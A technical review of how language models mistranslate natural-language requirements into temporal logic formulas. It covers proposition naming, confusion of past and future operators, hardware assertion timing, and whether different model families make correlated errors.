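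In a milder example from Danso and colleagues, "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, where p stands for joining the team and q for playing the flute. Several models treated the whole sentence as one proposition, particularly when the prompt gave few instructions. In a test of five older models on 144 sentences without temporal operators, a detailed prompt reduced extraction errors from 1,063 to 807. Complete failures fell from 275 to 9, but partly extracted phrases rose from 179 to 235.

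Propositions can also hide a change over time. Newcomb and Ochoa criticise ones that begin "the system state changes to", because it is unclear whether they describe a state or an event. Suppose the requirement is "after every request, the system eventually changes to standby", with r for a request and m for being in standby. The change itself is ¬m ∧ X m, so a correct formula is

G(r → F(¬m ∧ X m))

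If a model uses c for the change to standby, and an engineer connects c to m, the variable for being in standby, the tool checks G(r → F m) instead of the correct formula. On the trace {r, m}, {m}, {m}, …, the system is always in standby and never changes to it, so G(r → F m) is true even though the correct formula is false.

Phrases such as "rises above" cause the same problem with measurements. Ye and colleagues treat them as events only if the requirement explicitly describes a value crossing a threshold. Otherwise the proposition means that the value is above the threshold.

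### Negated and duplicate propositions

A model may define n as "there is no connection", so that "there is a connection" becomes ¬n. The formula can still be correct, but an engineer who maps n to a variable called "connected" reverses its meaning wherever n appears. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend defining propositions positively and putting the negation in the formula.

They also found models defining separate propositions for opposites, such as s for "connection successful" and u for "connection unsuccessful". LTL allows both to be true at once, so if the system must retry (r) when the connection is unsuccessful and must not retry when it is successful, the two requirements could conflict.

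- One proposition: G(¬s → r) ∧ G(s → ¬r)
- Two propositions: G(u → r) ∧ G(s → ¬r)

On the trace {s, u}, {s, u}, …, the first formula is true because the connection succeeds and the system doesn't retry. The second is false because u requires a retry. Adding r at every step doesn't make it true, because s forbids a retry. If s and u are inputs, a synthesis tool has to allow for this impossible situation and would report that no controller can satisfy the second formula.

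The two-proposition formula can also be too weak. On the trace {}, {}, …, neither s nor u holds, so this formula is vacuously true and the system never has to retry, while the first formula is false.

Adding the assumption G(u ↔ ¬s) fixes both problems if s and u are opposites. But before the first connection attempt, the connection may be neither successful nor unsuccessful. In that case the model's use of two propositions is correct, and the assumption should be G ¬(s ∧ u).

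### Supplying the propositions in advance

Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model the propositions to use but leave this for future work. Danso and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements and 56 sentences from Little Tricky Logic. When the model chose its own propositions, the researchers matched them to the reference by hand before comparing the formulas. The table shows the share of translations equivalent to the reference.

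| Prompt | Security, supplied | Security, model's own | Little Tricky Logic, supplied | Little Tricky Logic, model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 37.5% | 44.4% | 53.9% | 48.1% |
| No examples | 53.1% | 47.2% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| No examples, one self-revision | 59.4% | 40.0% | 50.9% | 49.0% |

Danso and colleagues conclude that supplying propositions matters much more for security requirements than for other requirements, citing gaps of 6 to 19 percentage points against 1 to 2. They overlook that supplying propositions lowered accuracy on security requirements by 7 points when the prompt included worked examples. The security percentages also seem to rest on only 32 to 36 formulas per prompt. Pooled across the prompts, 50% of the security formulas were correct with propositions supplied and 44% without, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

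The experiment probably understates the problem, because the hand matching repaired some mismatches that would stop a verification tool. In 2025, English and colleagues tested a harder version in which models had to connect everyday phrases to a system's variables, such as "long chair" to "bench". With placeholders for the propositions, nl2spec running on GPT-4.1-mini translated 88% to 92% of sentences correctly, depending on the dataset. When it also had to find the relevant phrases and match them to variables, its score fell to 30% to 35%. Even these scores may be too high, because they are identical to the scores in a test that only checks each formula on two example traces, which a wrong formula can pass.

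### Errors in everyday planning rules

In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a planning tool that translates users' rules into LTL and checks plans against them. Its translator is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, a small and now very old model. They examined its translations of 36 rules that people had written for planning a holiday, a meal or a wedding.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
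| Wrong name for a proposition | 13 |
| Unnecessary detail in a proposition | 4 |
| "And" or "or" missing | 4 |
| Wrong temporal operator | 0 |

In one example, the translator wrote mom_external_battery_charger where the reference had mom_takes_battery_charger. Such a mismatch may cause a good plan to fail because the checker can't find the action that the rule requires. Lee and colleagues regard these mismatches as easy to fix, and suggest choosing propositions from a list of names that the plan already uses.

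The missing connectives are more serious. One rule says the cook must get at least one snack during cooking. With the names shortened, the reference formula is F(cooking ∧ snack), but the translator wrote F snack. The translator's formula is true on the trace {snack}, {cooking}, {cooking}, …, even though the cook's only snack comes before cooking starts.

Lee and colleagues report 83.12% accuracy, but this is the average similarity between strings, so it doesn't show how many rules the translator got right. They found no temporal errors, but this is also limited evidence because one author both wrote the reference formulas and classified the errors. The printed rules are much simpler than the aerospace requirements, and most require one thing to happen before or during another. This simplicity may be why even a weak model chose the right temporal operators.

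## Confusing past and future

Many requirements make an event depend on something that happened earlier. For example, a shop ships an order only if the customer has already paid. Past operators, such as once (O) and yesterday (Y), match this wording closely, but most translation studies require future formulas. Cosler and colleagues' prompts include only X, U, G and F, and Newcomb and Ochoa also use only future operators. Danso and colleagues observe that almost all models fine-tuned for this task support only future operators. A translator then has to restate the requirement with future operators, and can easily get the direction of time wrong.

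### One ordering, written forwards and backwards

The nl2spec sentence "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand" describes an ordering. Let a mean that the customer pays and b that the shop ships the order. The benchmark's reference formula uses future operators, but past operators can express the same requirement:

- Future: (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b))
- Past: G(b → Y O a)

The future formula means that if the shop ever ships, the customer pays at some step before the first shipment. The past formula means that whenever the shop ships, the customer has paid at an earlier step. Y goes back one step, and O covers that step and all earlier ones.

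The two formulas allow the same traces. If b never holds, both are vacuously true. Otherwise, let i be the first step at which b holds. The past formula requires a at some step before i, and that a also satisfies the requirement for every later b. The future formula requires a step where a holds, with no b at or before it, so that step must also come before i.

This equivalence holds only at the first step of the trace. On the trace {a}, {b}, {}, …, the two formulas differ at the second step. The past formula is true there because O includes the payment at the first step. The future formula is false because b already holds and the payment is in the past. Replacing one formula with the other inside a larger formula, such as after an X, can therefore change the meaning.

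Dropping Y also changes the meaning. G(b → O a) allows payment and shipping at the same step, because O includes the present. The word "beforehand" rules this out, although a shop might accept it.

The future version is harder to write correctly, even for experts. As described earlier, the extended nl2spec prompt contains an error in a similar ordering, where a has to wait for b, which it writes as ¬a U b. The past formula G(a → Y O b) is correct.

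### An ordering turned into a promise

The table compares the intended ordering with three wrong formulas. The wrong formulas are illustrations, not recorded model outputs.

| Trace | Intended ordering | G(b → F a) | G(a → F b) | F(a ∧ X F b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {}, … | true | false | true | true |
| {b}, {a}, {}, … | false | true | false | false |
| {a}, {}, {}, … | true | true | false | false |
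| {b}, {}, {}, … | false | false | true | false |
| {}, {}, {}, … | true | true | true | false |

G(b → F a) has the right antecedent but requires the payment in the future instead of the past. It allows the shop to ship before collecting payment and rejects the trace where the customer pays first.

G(a → F b) requires every payment to lead eventually to a shipment. This is a response requirement that protects the customer, whereas the original sentence protects the shop, which this formula allows to ship to somebody who never pays. The last formula, F(a ∧ X F b), requires a payment and a later shipment, so it fails if nobody buys anything.

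Some specification languages give these meanings separate names. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one for restricting a language model's tool calls. If a particular call occurs, the "Before" constraint requires another call earlier, and "After" requires one later. "Seq" requires the whole sequence to happen. LTL expresses all three with the same few operators, so a small slip can turn one into another.

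It is unclear how often models make these mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa deliberately included ordering and response requirements among their 15 requirements, but none of their nine fault types is reversing the direction of time. They could have counted a formula like G(b → F a) as an incorrectly used operator or as a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated.

One possible cause is that models treat the order in which a sentence mentions events as the order in which they happen. The nl2spec sentence mentions b first, although a must happen first, so this error would produce G(b → F a). The two orders often differ in ordinary writing too. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) reports that in a set of annotated articles, only 1,866 of 3,333 event pairs, or 56%, appeared in chronological order.

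*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this habit in recent models. Four models had to identify how events in a narrative were related in time, and all were less accurate on before/after pairs when the later event came first in the text. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 54% to 42%, GPT-6-Luna's from 44% to 28%, Gemini's from 45% to 21% and Qwen's from 26% to 18%. About three quarters of the wrong answers from the first three models matched the order of narration, compared with 47% for Qwen. A regression found no significant effect of narration order, but it could not have detected one with the controls it used.

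Accuracy also depended on the order in which the prompt listed the two events. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of the pairs it answered, except when both the narration and the list reversed the chronology, where it was right on 74%. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern and fell to 71%. Gemini did badly whenever the list was reversed, whatever the order of narration. The tests used stories rather than requirements, so the results make the explanation plausible but don't show that it accounts for wrong formulas.

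### Yesterday, once, historically and since

A translation can correctly refer to the past but use the wrong past operator. Suppose a file may open (f) only if the user has entered the password (p) and has not logged out (l) since. The correct formula is G(f → (¬l S p)). The table compares it with formulas that use the other three past operators.

| Trace | ¬l S p (since) | O p (once) | Y p (yesterday) | H p (historically) |
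|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p}, {f}, {}, … | true | true | true | false |
| {p}, {}, {f}, {}, … | true | true | false | false |
| {p}, {l}, {f}, {}, … | false | true | false | false |
| {p, f}, {}, {}, … | true | true | false | true |

Each column heading gives only the consequent of the full formula, G(f → …). The O version is the most dangerous on these traces because it lets the file open after the user has logged out. Y requires the password exactly one step earlier, and H requires it at every step so far, so both block legitimate access.

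Swapping the operands of "since" is even worse. The formula G(f → (p S ¬l)) is true on the trace {f}, {}, …, where nobody ever enters a password, because ¬l alone satisfies p S ¬l at any step without a logout.

Danso and colleagues report that models occasionally confused related past operators, such as Y and H, but that the main problems were scope and the interaction of Y, S and implication. Their example is the sentence "It previously held that if x1 was true then x2 was true before that". Models often nested Y and S wrongly in their translations. S may appear because O x2 can also be written as true S x2.

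The paper gives neither the reference formula nor the outputs, but a constructed example shows the difficulty. If "previously" means one step ago, a correct formula is Y(x1 → Y O x2). A translator who applies "previously" to each half separately might write (Y x1) → (Y x2). Both formulas describe the past, so the table gives their values at the third step.

| First three steps | Y(x1 → Y O x2) | (Y x1) → (Y x2) |
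|---|---|---|
| {x2}, {x1}, {} | true | false |
| {}, {x1, x2}, {} | false | true |

"Before that" is relative to the step where x1 was true, but the second formula doesn't express this. The sentence is also ambiguous because "previously" could mean at some earlier step, Y O(x1 → Y O x2), or at every earlier step, Y H(x1 → Y O x2).

English words can also mislead. Cosler and colleagues could not get their tool to translate five of the nl2spec sentences, including "Once a happened, b won't happen again". Here "once" means "after", whereas the temporal operator called "once" (O) means "at this step or an earlier one". The reference translation is G(a → X G ¬b), and an equivalent past formula is G(b → ¬Y O a).

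Models also had trouble recognising valid past formulas. Danso and colleagues asked five of their models whether each of 299 formulas was well formed. The models frequently rejected valid formulas containing Y, H or S, and sometimes accepted an S with nothing on its left. Even with a full grammar in the prompt, they rejected about half of all valid formulas, though this figure includes formulas without past operators.

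### No past at the first step

No step comes before the first, so at that step Y p is false, O p and H p both reduce to p, and p S q reduces to q. The formula G Y p, "at every step, the pump was on one step earlier", is therefore false on every trace, even if the pump never stops. Replacing Y with Z, a variant that is true at the first step, fixes this, and G Z p is equivalent to G p.

Omitting G from a past formula removes nearly all of the requirement. Without G, b → Y O a only forbids b at the first step. A monitor can evaluate this formula at every step, which has the same effect as putting G in front. An engineer who copies the formula from a monitor into a model checker has to add the G.

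### Do models do worse with past operators?

We found only one experiment that scores models' past-time formulas, run by Danso and colleagues. They rephrased requirements with past-time constructions to make 294 sentences, each paired with a past-time reference formula, and gave the models the propositions. They tested the same seven older models with the same three kinds of prompt as in their future-time experiment, and used NuSMV to check whether the models' formulas were equivalent to the reference formulas.

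One paper concludes that models did slightly worse with past formulas than with future ones, but the detailed results in its appendix suggest that they did better with past formulas.

| Prompt | Past, published average | Future, published average | Past, comparable formulas only | Future, comparable formulas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 43.9% | 31.9% | 56% | 42% |
| Detailed | 45.5% | 32.1% | 60% | 43% |
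| Python | 52.6% | 46.2% | 66% | 58% |

The published averages count many unusable outputs as wrong. The last two columns, calculated from the appendix, exclude formulas that NuSMV could not compare with the reference. Across all prompts, 60% of the comparable past formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 47% of the future ones. The published score for past formulas is higher than the one for future formulas in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and prompt setting.

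The paper's summary table makes the two tasks look closer than this, with best scores of 72.96% for past formulas and 72.13% for future ones. The past score matches the appendix, where 197 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 270 comparable formulas were equivalent. The future score, credited to a Claude Sonnet model, does not appear in the appendix. The best future result there is 65%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even after excluding the formulas that NuSMV could not compare.

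The summary also lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at 65.56% on both tasks with the minimal prompt. That figure matches its past result, 158 of 241, but its best future result with this prompt was 186 of 363, or 51%. Somebody probably copied the past figure into the future row.

These results don't prove that past formulas are easier, because the two tests used different sentences. The rephrased sentences may follow their formulas more closely, as the phrase "it previously held that" does.

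The equivalence test could also have inflated the scores for past-time formulas. NuSMV evaluates a formula at the first step, where O a, H a and a all mean the same thing. Without G in front of the formulas, the test would therefore accept any of the three as a translation of any other. Danso and colleagues don't say whether they added G, but they may have, because they found nesting errors, some of which a first-step test would miss.

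The paper's claim that the Python prompt improved past-time translation is also doubtful. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested only with the Python prompt. Two others were tested with both the Python and the detailed prompt, and neither did better with Python. On comparable formulas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66% with the detailed prompt and 65% with Python, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 66% to 57%. However, these two models' future-time results showed signs of a data-processing fault, and most of their past-time settings also have nearly twice as many outputs as sentences.

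The detailed prompt may have caused errors of its own. The version included for the future task defines p S q as requiring both p and q at the current step. Under that definition, a user who entered the password one step ago could not open the file. The paper does not include the prompt for the past task, so that prompt may or may not contain the same mistake.

### Generating both directions from one sentence

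With NASA's requirements tool FRET, the translator doesn't have to choose between past and future operators. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how a user writes a requirement in a restricted English called FRETish, and FRET generates one formula with only future operators and another with only past operators. The past version then goes to Ogma, a tool used in monitoring robots. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the future version goes to NuSMV for model checking, while other tools use the past version to check whether any system could meet the requirements.

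FRETish has a timing field with ten options, including "before", so a model can express an ordering by choosing a word instead of nesting operators. However, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) notes that FRET assumes "eventually" if the user leaves the field empty. A model that omits "before" could therefore turn an ordering requirement into a response requirement without any warning.

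Mendoza and colleagues had language models write FRETish for most of their benchmarks and another restricted language for the rest. Across all the benchmarks, their tool found a plausible formula 1.57 times as often as the best alternative with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. They compared only future formulas and did not report orderings separately, so their results don't show that the gain came from fewer mistakes about past and future.

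FRET derives both the past and future formulas from the same FRETish sentence, so if the sentence is correct, both formulas should be too. An error in the sentence would appear in both formulas, so comparing them would not expose it.

The evidence on past operators is therefore limited to one experiment, which used models that are now old and produced unreliable counts. No test of past-time translation was found for newer models such as GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

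### Assertions about the wrong clock cycle

Hardware assertions have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A circuit updates its registers on clock ticks, and an assertion has to refer to the right tick. In SystemVerilog assertions, |-> checks the consequent in the same clock cycle as the antecedent, and |=> checks it in the next one.

Menon, Miftah and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Hardware Verification*, describe confusion between cycles as a common fault. They gave GPT-4o the code for a register that returns to idle as soon as a reset signal arrives. It used |=> in every assertion, including the one about the reset. With r for "reset is active" and i for "the register is idle", the intended assertion is G(r → i), but GPT-4o wrote the equivalent of G(r → X i).

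On the trace {r}, {i}, {}, …, the register becomes idle one cycle late, so the intended formula is false, but GPT-4o's is true. A correct circuit should still pass GPT-4o's assertion, because the register keeps its idle value until the next tick. However, the assertion would miss a late reset.

Another of the printed assertions has a more serious timing error. When no reset is active, the register copies its input at each tick, so its value in one cycle should equal the input from the cycle before. GPT-4o instead compared the register with the input in the same cycle. The example below shows the difference for a one-bit register q with input d, leaving out the reset.

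| Trace | G(d → X q), correct | G(d → X(q ↔ d)), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| {d}, {q}, {}, … | true | false |
| {d}, {}, {}, … | false | true |

On the first trace, the register copies the input correctly, but GPT-4o's assertion fails because the input has since changed. On the second trace, the assertion passes even though the register loses the value. Replacing d with Y d in the consequent would fix the assertion, and SystemVerilog has $past for this purpose.

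Menon and colleagues trained smaller open models on examples of code paired with correct assertions. The best model outperformed GPT-4o by up to 24.14%, but that figure covers all kinds of assertion errors. The models also worked from hardware code, which specifies timing exactly, while English requirements often do not.

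## Whether different model families make the same errors

Many of the wrong formulas that researchers have printed come from OpenAI models, such as Codex, GPT-4o and GPT 5-mini. Models from other developers may make the same errors, but that could mean three different things:

- Models find the same kinds of sentence hard.
- Models fail on the same individual sentences.
- Models give the same wrong formula for a sentence.

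Suppose one model translates "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b) and another translates it as a → b. Both translations are wrong, but an equivalence test would show that the formulas differ. If both models write G(a ∧ b), the test would miss the error.

There is good evidence that the same kinds of sentence are hard for different models, and weaker evidence that the models fail on the same individual sentences. There is almost no evidence on whether they write the same wrong LTL formulas.

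### What makes a formula hard for every model

The best evidence comes from the benchmark that Bayat and colleagues published in June 2026. They used Spot to generate 897 distinct random formulas, then added 578 rewritten versions with the same meaning, for a total of 1,475. Fixed grammar rules turned each formula into a literal English sentence. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each paraphrased that sentence, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs including the literal versions.

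| Model | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Bayat and colleagues then asked which properties of a formula predicted failure. They tested the number of states and transitions in its minimised Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. They also tested formula size, which is the number of operators and propositions, so G(r → F g) has size 5. Because formulas of different sizes can have the same meaning, they measured both the formula as written and the smallest equivalent formula in the benchmark. The other two properties were temporal depth and the length of the English sentence.

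For each model, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct translation, p / (1 − p), from all five properties at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅

Each x is measured in standard deviations, so increasing one property by one standard deviation while the others stay fixed multiplies the odds of success by e^b, where b is that property's coefficient. The table gives the coefficients combined across the five models. Its third column shows how the chance of success would change for a model that starts at 50%.

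| Property | Combined coefficient | 50% chance becomes | Range across models | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton size | −0.815 | 31% | −1.360 to −0.319 | 60% |
| Smallest equivalent formula | −0.438 | 39% | −0.504 to −0.357 | 0% |
| Temporal depth | −0.257 | 44% | −0.362 to −0.151 | 49% |
| Sentence length | −0.090 | 48% | −0.249 to 0.012 | 26% |
| Formula size as written | −0.088 | 48% | −0.145 to −0.020 | 0% |

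Automaton size, the size of the smallest equivalent formula, and temporal depth have negative coefficients for all five models. The effects of formula size and depth are statistically significant for every model, and the effect of automaton size is significant for four. Sentence length matters much less when the other properties are held fixed, so a long sentence with a simple meaning is probably easier to translate than a short sentence with a complicated one.

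The last column gives I², which estimates how much of the variation between the models' coefficients is real rather than sampling error. For the size of the smallest equivalent formula it is 0%, so there is no sign that formula size affects some models more than others. For automaton size it is 60%. All the models do worse with more complicated automata, but the effect is apparently much larger for some than for others. The same increase in automaton size would lower a 50% chance of success to 20% for the most affected model, but only to 42% for the least affected.

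These heterogeneity figures are rough because they come from only five models. All five translated the same sentences, so a quirk of the benchmark could shift their coefficients in the same direction and make the models look more alike than they are. The properties also tend to increase together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Danso and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task, asking older GPT, Gemini and Claude models whether a trace satisfied a formula. The models were reliable on formulas with one temporal operator and got worse as nesting increased. They often misjudged X X X X F p, which only requires p to hold at the fifth step or later.

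Almost any translator would struggle with complicated formulas, so models from different developers can be expected to as well. Two models could both do worse on deep formulas and still fail on different ones. The regressions also leave much of the difficulty unexplained. If a correct and an incorrect translation are picked at random, the regression gives the correct one the higher predicted chance of success in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

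### Shared failures caused by faulty sentences

When every model mistranslates a sentence, the problem may be in the sentence rather than the models. Bayat and colleagues looked for paraphrases that none of the five models had translated correctly, reviewed them by hand and rewrote those that needed it. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. The rewrites raised the average success rate by 9.3 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 10.7 points with them.

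If the 29.3% refers to all 4,425 paraphrases, the reviewers rewrote about 1,300 sentences that every model had mistranslated. The gain of 9.3 points then implies that the models translated about 42% of the rewritten versions correctly, on average. A large proportion of the shared failures therefore came from the wording and not from a common weakness in LTL, although some of the new sentences may have been easier as well as more accurate.

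The review covered only sentences that all five models failed. If a paraphrase had the wrong meaning but one model still returned the reference formula, nobody checked the paraphrase, and the other four models' failures still count as errors. If reviewers rewrote sentences that were correct but awkward, they removed genuine shared failures. The benchmark's remaining overlap in errors could therefore be too high or too low.

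Success rates alone don't show how much the models' failures overlap. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 32.3% of the sentences and GPT-5.5 on 37.2%. At those rates, the models could share no failures, or GPT-5.5 could have failed on every sentence that Claude did. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on about 12% of the sentences. The paper doesn't give the actual overlap.

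### Failures on the same requirements

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models on 15 requirements. Four models failed all five attempts at requirement 6, about manual override, and three failed all five at requirement 8, about who may talk during a call. The published averages also imply that one model never translated requirement 15 correctly, and that every model translated each of the other 12 correctly at least once.

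Eight of the 90 combinations of model and requirement were complete failures. GPT 5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 had two each, and the other four models had one each.

To see how surprising this is, suppose that each model's complete failures fall on requirements chosen at random. Any particular requirement then has a 1/15 chance of being a complete failure for each of the four models with one, and a 2/15 chance for each of the two models with two. The chance that at least four of the six models fail it is

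8,065 / 11,390,625 ≈ 0.07%

This could happen on any of 15 requirements, so the chance of seeing it on at least one is about 1.1%. By the same reasoning, the chance that all eight failures would fall on just three requirements is at most 0.06%.

Models from different developers also failed on the same requirements. The test included two models each from OpenAI and Google and one each from Anthropic and NVIDIA. Because no developer had more than two, the four failures on requirement 6 and the three on requirement 8 must each involve at least two developers. The published tables don't identify which models failed together, so they don't show whether two models from the same developer fail on the same requirements more often than two from different developers.

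The two older models in Cosler and colleagues' test, Codex and Bloom, show a similar overlap. Codex solved all five sentences that Bloom solved. If Bloom's successes had been a random selection from the 36 sentences, the chance of this would have been about 1.2%.

### Why uneven difficulty weakens the inference

These calculations reject the hypothesis that failures are scattered at random, which was never plausible because some requirements are harder than others. Hard requirements produce shared failures even if the models have nothing else in common.

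Let θ be the chance that a model fails on a particular sentence. If two models fail independently on each sentence, the chance that both fail on it is θ². Averaged over all sentences, this is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose a model never fails on half of the sentences and fails on 60% of the other half, so its overall failure rate is 30%. Two such models would both fail on 18% of the sentences, rather than the 9% predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates, because all the failures are in the hard half.

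Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements vary enough in difficulty to roughly double how often two independent models would both fail. The average failure rate was 25%, so both models would fail on about 6% of attempts if every requirement were equally hard. Using the actual failure rate for each requirement raises this to 13%.

The same correction applies to the complete failures. The next table assumes that all six models have the same chance of success on a given requirement and that each attempt is independent.

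| Requirement | Correct translations, of 30 | Chance that a model fails all five | Models that did | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 40% | 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 8 | 21% | 3 | 11% |
| 15 | 14 | 4% | 1 | 23% |

None of these results is surprising once difficulty is taken into account. Correcting for difficulty weakens the inference from shared failures to a specific common cause, such as similar training data. The correction is partly circular, however, because the difficulty estimates come from the same 30 translations as the failures. The shared failures still matter in practice, because an engineer who tries two models on requirement 6 will probably get two wrong formulas, whatever the cause.

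Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the old idea of having several teams write the same program separately, which was meant to keep a fault in one version from appearing in the others. Eckhardt and Lee showed theoretically that such versions can't be assumed to fail independently, and a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found strongly correlated failures in programs written by people.

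The two hardest requirements also show that models differ. On requirement 6, one model produced four of the five correct translations. If the correct translations had been distributed at random among the 30 attempts, the chance that some model would get at least four of them is about 0.5%. On requirement 8, one model was right all five times, and the corresponding chance is about 0.2%. So at least one model could usually translate a sentence that most of the others got wrong.

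### The same mistake without the same formula

There appears to be no published study that compares wrong LTL formulas between model families. The nearest evidence is qualitative. Newcomb and Ochoa report that models often wrote the implication in requirement 6 in the wrong direction, but print only GPT 5-mini's version:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Another model could make the same mistake and leave out X:

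G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p)

On the trace {a, p}, {}, {}, …, the second formula is true and the first is false, because p does not hold at the second step. Neither formula forbids the override, yet an equivalence test would classify them as different. Requirement 8 presents the reverse problem. Some formulas omitted the speaker and others omitted the listeners, and a researcher could label both errors "missing clause" although the formulas allow quite different behaviour.

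Danso and colleagues name misplaced temporal operators as the main failure for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models they tested, but they don't give separate counts for each family. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) tested a system built on a different kind of model, Google's Flan-T5-XL, which they had trained on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and specifications. They sorted 100 of its wrong formulas by error type by hand, excluding any that were contradictory or true of every trace.

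| Error in the Flan-T5 system | Share of 100 formulas |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope | 41% |
| Confusion between until, weak until and release | 28% |
| Wrong, missing or invented proposition | 17% |
| Misunderstood context | 9% |
| Other | 5% |

Their example of a scope error is writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). On the trace {p}, {q}, {}, …, the intended formula is true because q is false at the first step, which makes q → r true there. The wrong formula is false because p U q holds at the first step and r does not.

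Scope is again the main problem, as Danso and colleagues found for general-purpose models. But Quansah and Bonnah also ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their requirements, and report that the main problem for those three was different. They often used propositions that did not match the definitions supplied in the prompt. With five examples, the three models got similar shares of the formulas right (14.7%, 12.9% and 15.4%). They apparently had the same main weakness, but Quansah and Bonnah don't say how often any two of them produced equivalent wrong formulas.

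*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared errors on a related task, though not between model families. Language models wrote formal specifications for programming problems, and the researchers used an automatic solver to check how often pairs of incorrect specifications were equivalent.

| Programming benchmark | Both in one specification language | In two different languages |
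|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

Two wrong specifications usually had different meanings, although up to a quarter of the pairs had the same meaning. Changing the specification language reduced this agreement but did not eliminate it. The result may not hold for LTL, where formulas are often shorter and a sentence may have only one or two plausible misreadings.

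### How to measure agreement between wrong answers

General research on language models has better measures of shared error than the translation studies do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and adjusts it for the agreement expected by chance:

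k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models with accuracies A and B err independently, the expected share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong is AB + (1 − A)(1 − B). Adjusting for this expected agreement matters because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. At 90% accuracy each, two independent models would agree on 82% of questions.

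Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it can't show whether models make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues devised a measure called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", that counts agreement only when the models choose the same answer, right or wrong. It can also account for each model's confidence. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

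Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

In a hypothetical example of the three measures applied to LTL, two models each translate 70 of 100 sentences correctly. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. The rows of the table differ in how many of the 20 pairs of wrong formulas are equivalent. CAPA is calculated without confidence, on the assumption that two independent models would practically never write the same wrong formula by chance.

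| Equivalent wrong formulas, of 20 | Error consistency | CAPA | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 100% |

Error consistency stays the same throughout because it depends only on which sentences the models get wrong. CAPA rises with the number of matching formulas, but it is above zero even when none match, because the models get the same sentences right more often than they would by chance. The last column most directly measures whether models write the same wrong formula.

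### Agreement within and between families

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than they would have by choosing at random. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

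However, models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and the question itself may lead two models to the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Ambiguous nl2spec sentences such as "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" probably have the same effect, since models that all chose the more natural reading would agree on a "wrong" formula because of the English wording.

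Later studies use stricter baselines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the test to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards a particular wrong answer, then tests whether a given pair agrees more than expected. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and several Claude models to see how often they would match by chance. Its results suggest that the two companies' models share some confident errors, but the test had only 46 questions.

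Kim and colleagues also estimated how much a shared developer adds to agreement. On Helm, it added only 2 percentage points, whereas agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the HuggingFace data, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

Company names can be a poor guide to how closely two models are related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

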